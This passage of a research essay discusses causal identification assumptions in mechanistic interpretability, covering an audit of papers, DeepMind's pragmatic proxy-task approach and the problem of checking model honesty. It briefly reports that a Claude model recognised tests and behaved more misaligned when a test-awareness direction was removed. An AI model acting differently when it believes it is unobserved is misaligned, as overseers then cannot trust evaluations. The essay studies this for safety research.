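No sample size can remove the need for assumptions. A researcher who concludes from a swap that a variable represents the diamond has to assume, for example, that the swap didn't activate a normally dormant path. Economists call these identification assumptions and usually state them when making causal claims.

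Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether interpretability researchers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. In ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of method, they found no section devoted to these assumptions. Six papers discussed some of them and four stated none. Eight supported a causal claim at least partly with a performance measure, such as the effect of a swap, without separately explaining why the measure supported the claim. The other two mainly aimed to criticise such measures.

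A larger audit of 30 papers found the same habit in 19 to 26 of them, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements between two coders. Lin and Liu stress that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but this adds little because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues. The coders' agreement was also modest (0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The audit is decent evidence that the habit is widespread among well-known papers, but it doesn't reliably show how common the habit is in the field.

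Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science by saying that authors who don't want to meet the standard can avoid causal language.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made a stronger case for the engineering view. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's move from trying to understand models completely to solving problems that it can check on current models. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted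 a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%, so they learned something important without a full account of the mechanism.

The team thinks researchers fool themselves easily, so it wants each project to have a proxy task, an objective test of progress towards the real goal. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures of reconstruction and sparsity that it didn't know how to interpret. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly want to judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible.

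Joshi and colleagues answer that researchers need causal assumptions to know when success on a proxy task should carry over to new conditions. Even in the Claude example, the 8% is informative only if the subtraction removed the model's awareness of being tested, rather than causing misbehaviour in some other way.

The engineering standard is enough for many purposes. A developer who only wants to change the predictor's forecasts can try an intervention and see whether it works. But a proxy task for honesty about the diamond can be scored only when someone knows whether the diamond is there. If no human can detect a theft, the researcher has to rely on assumptions about whether the variable still works as it did in the tests.
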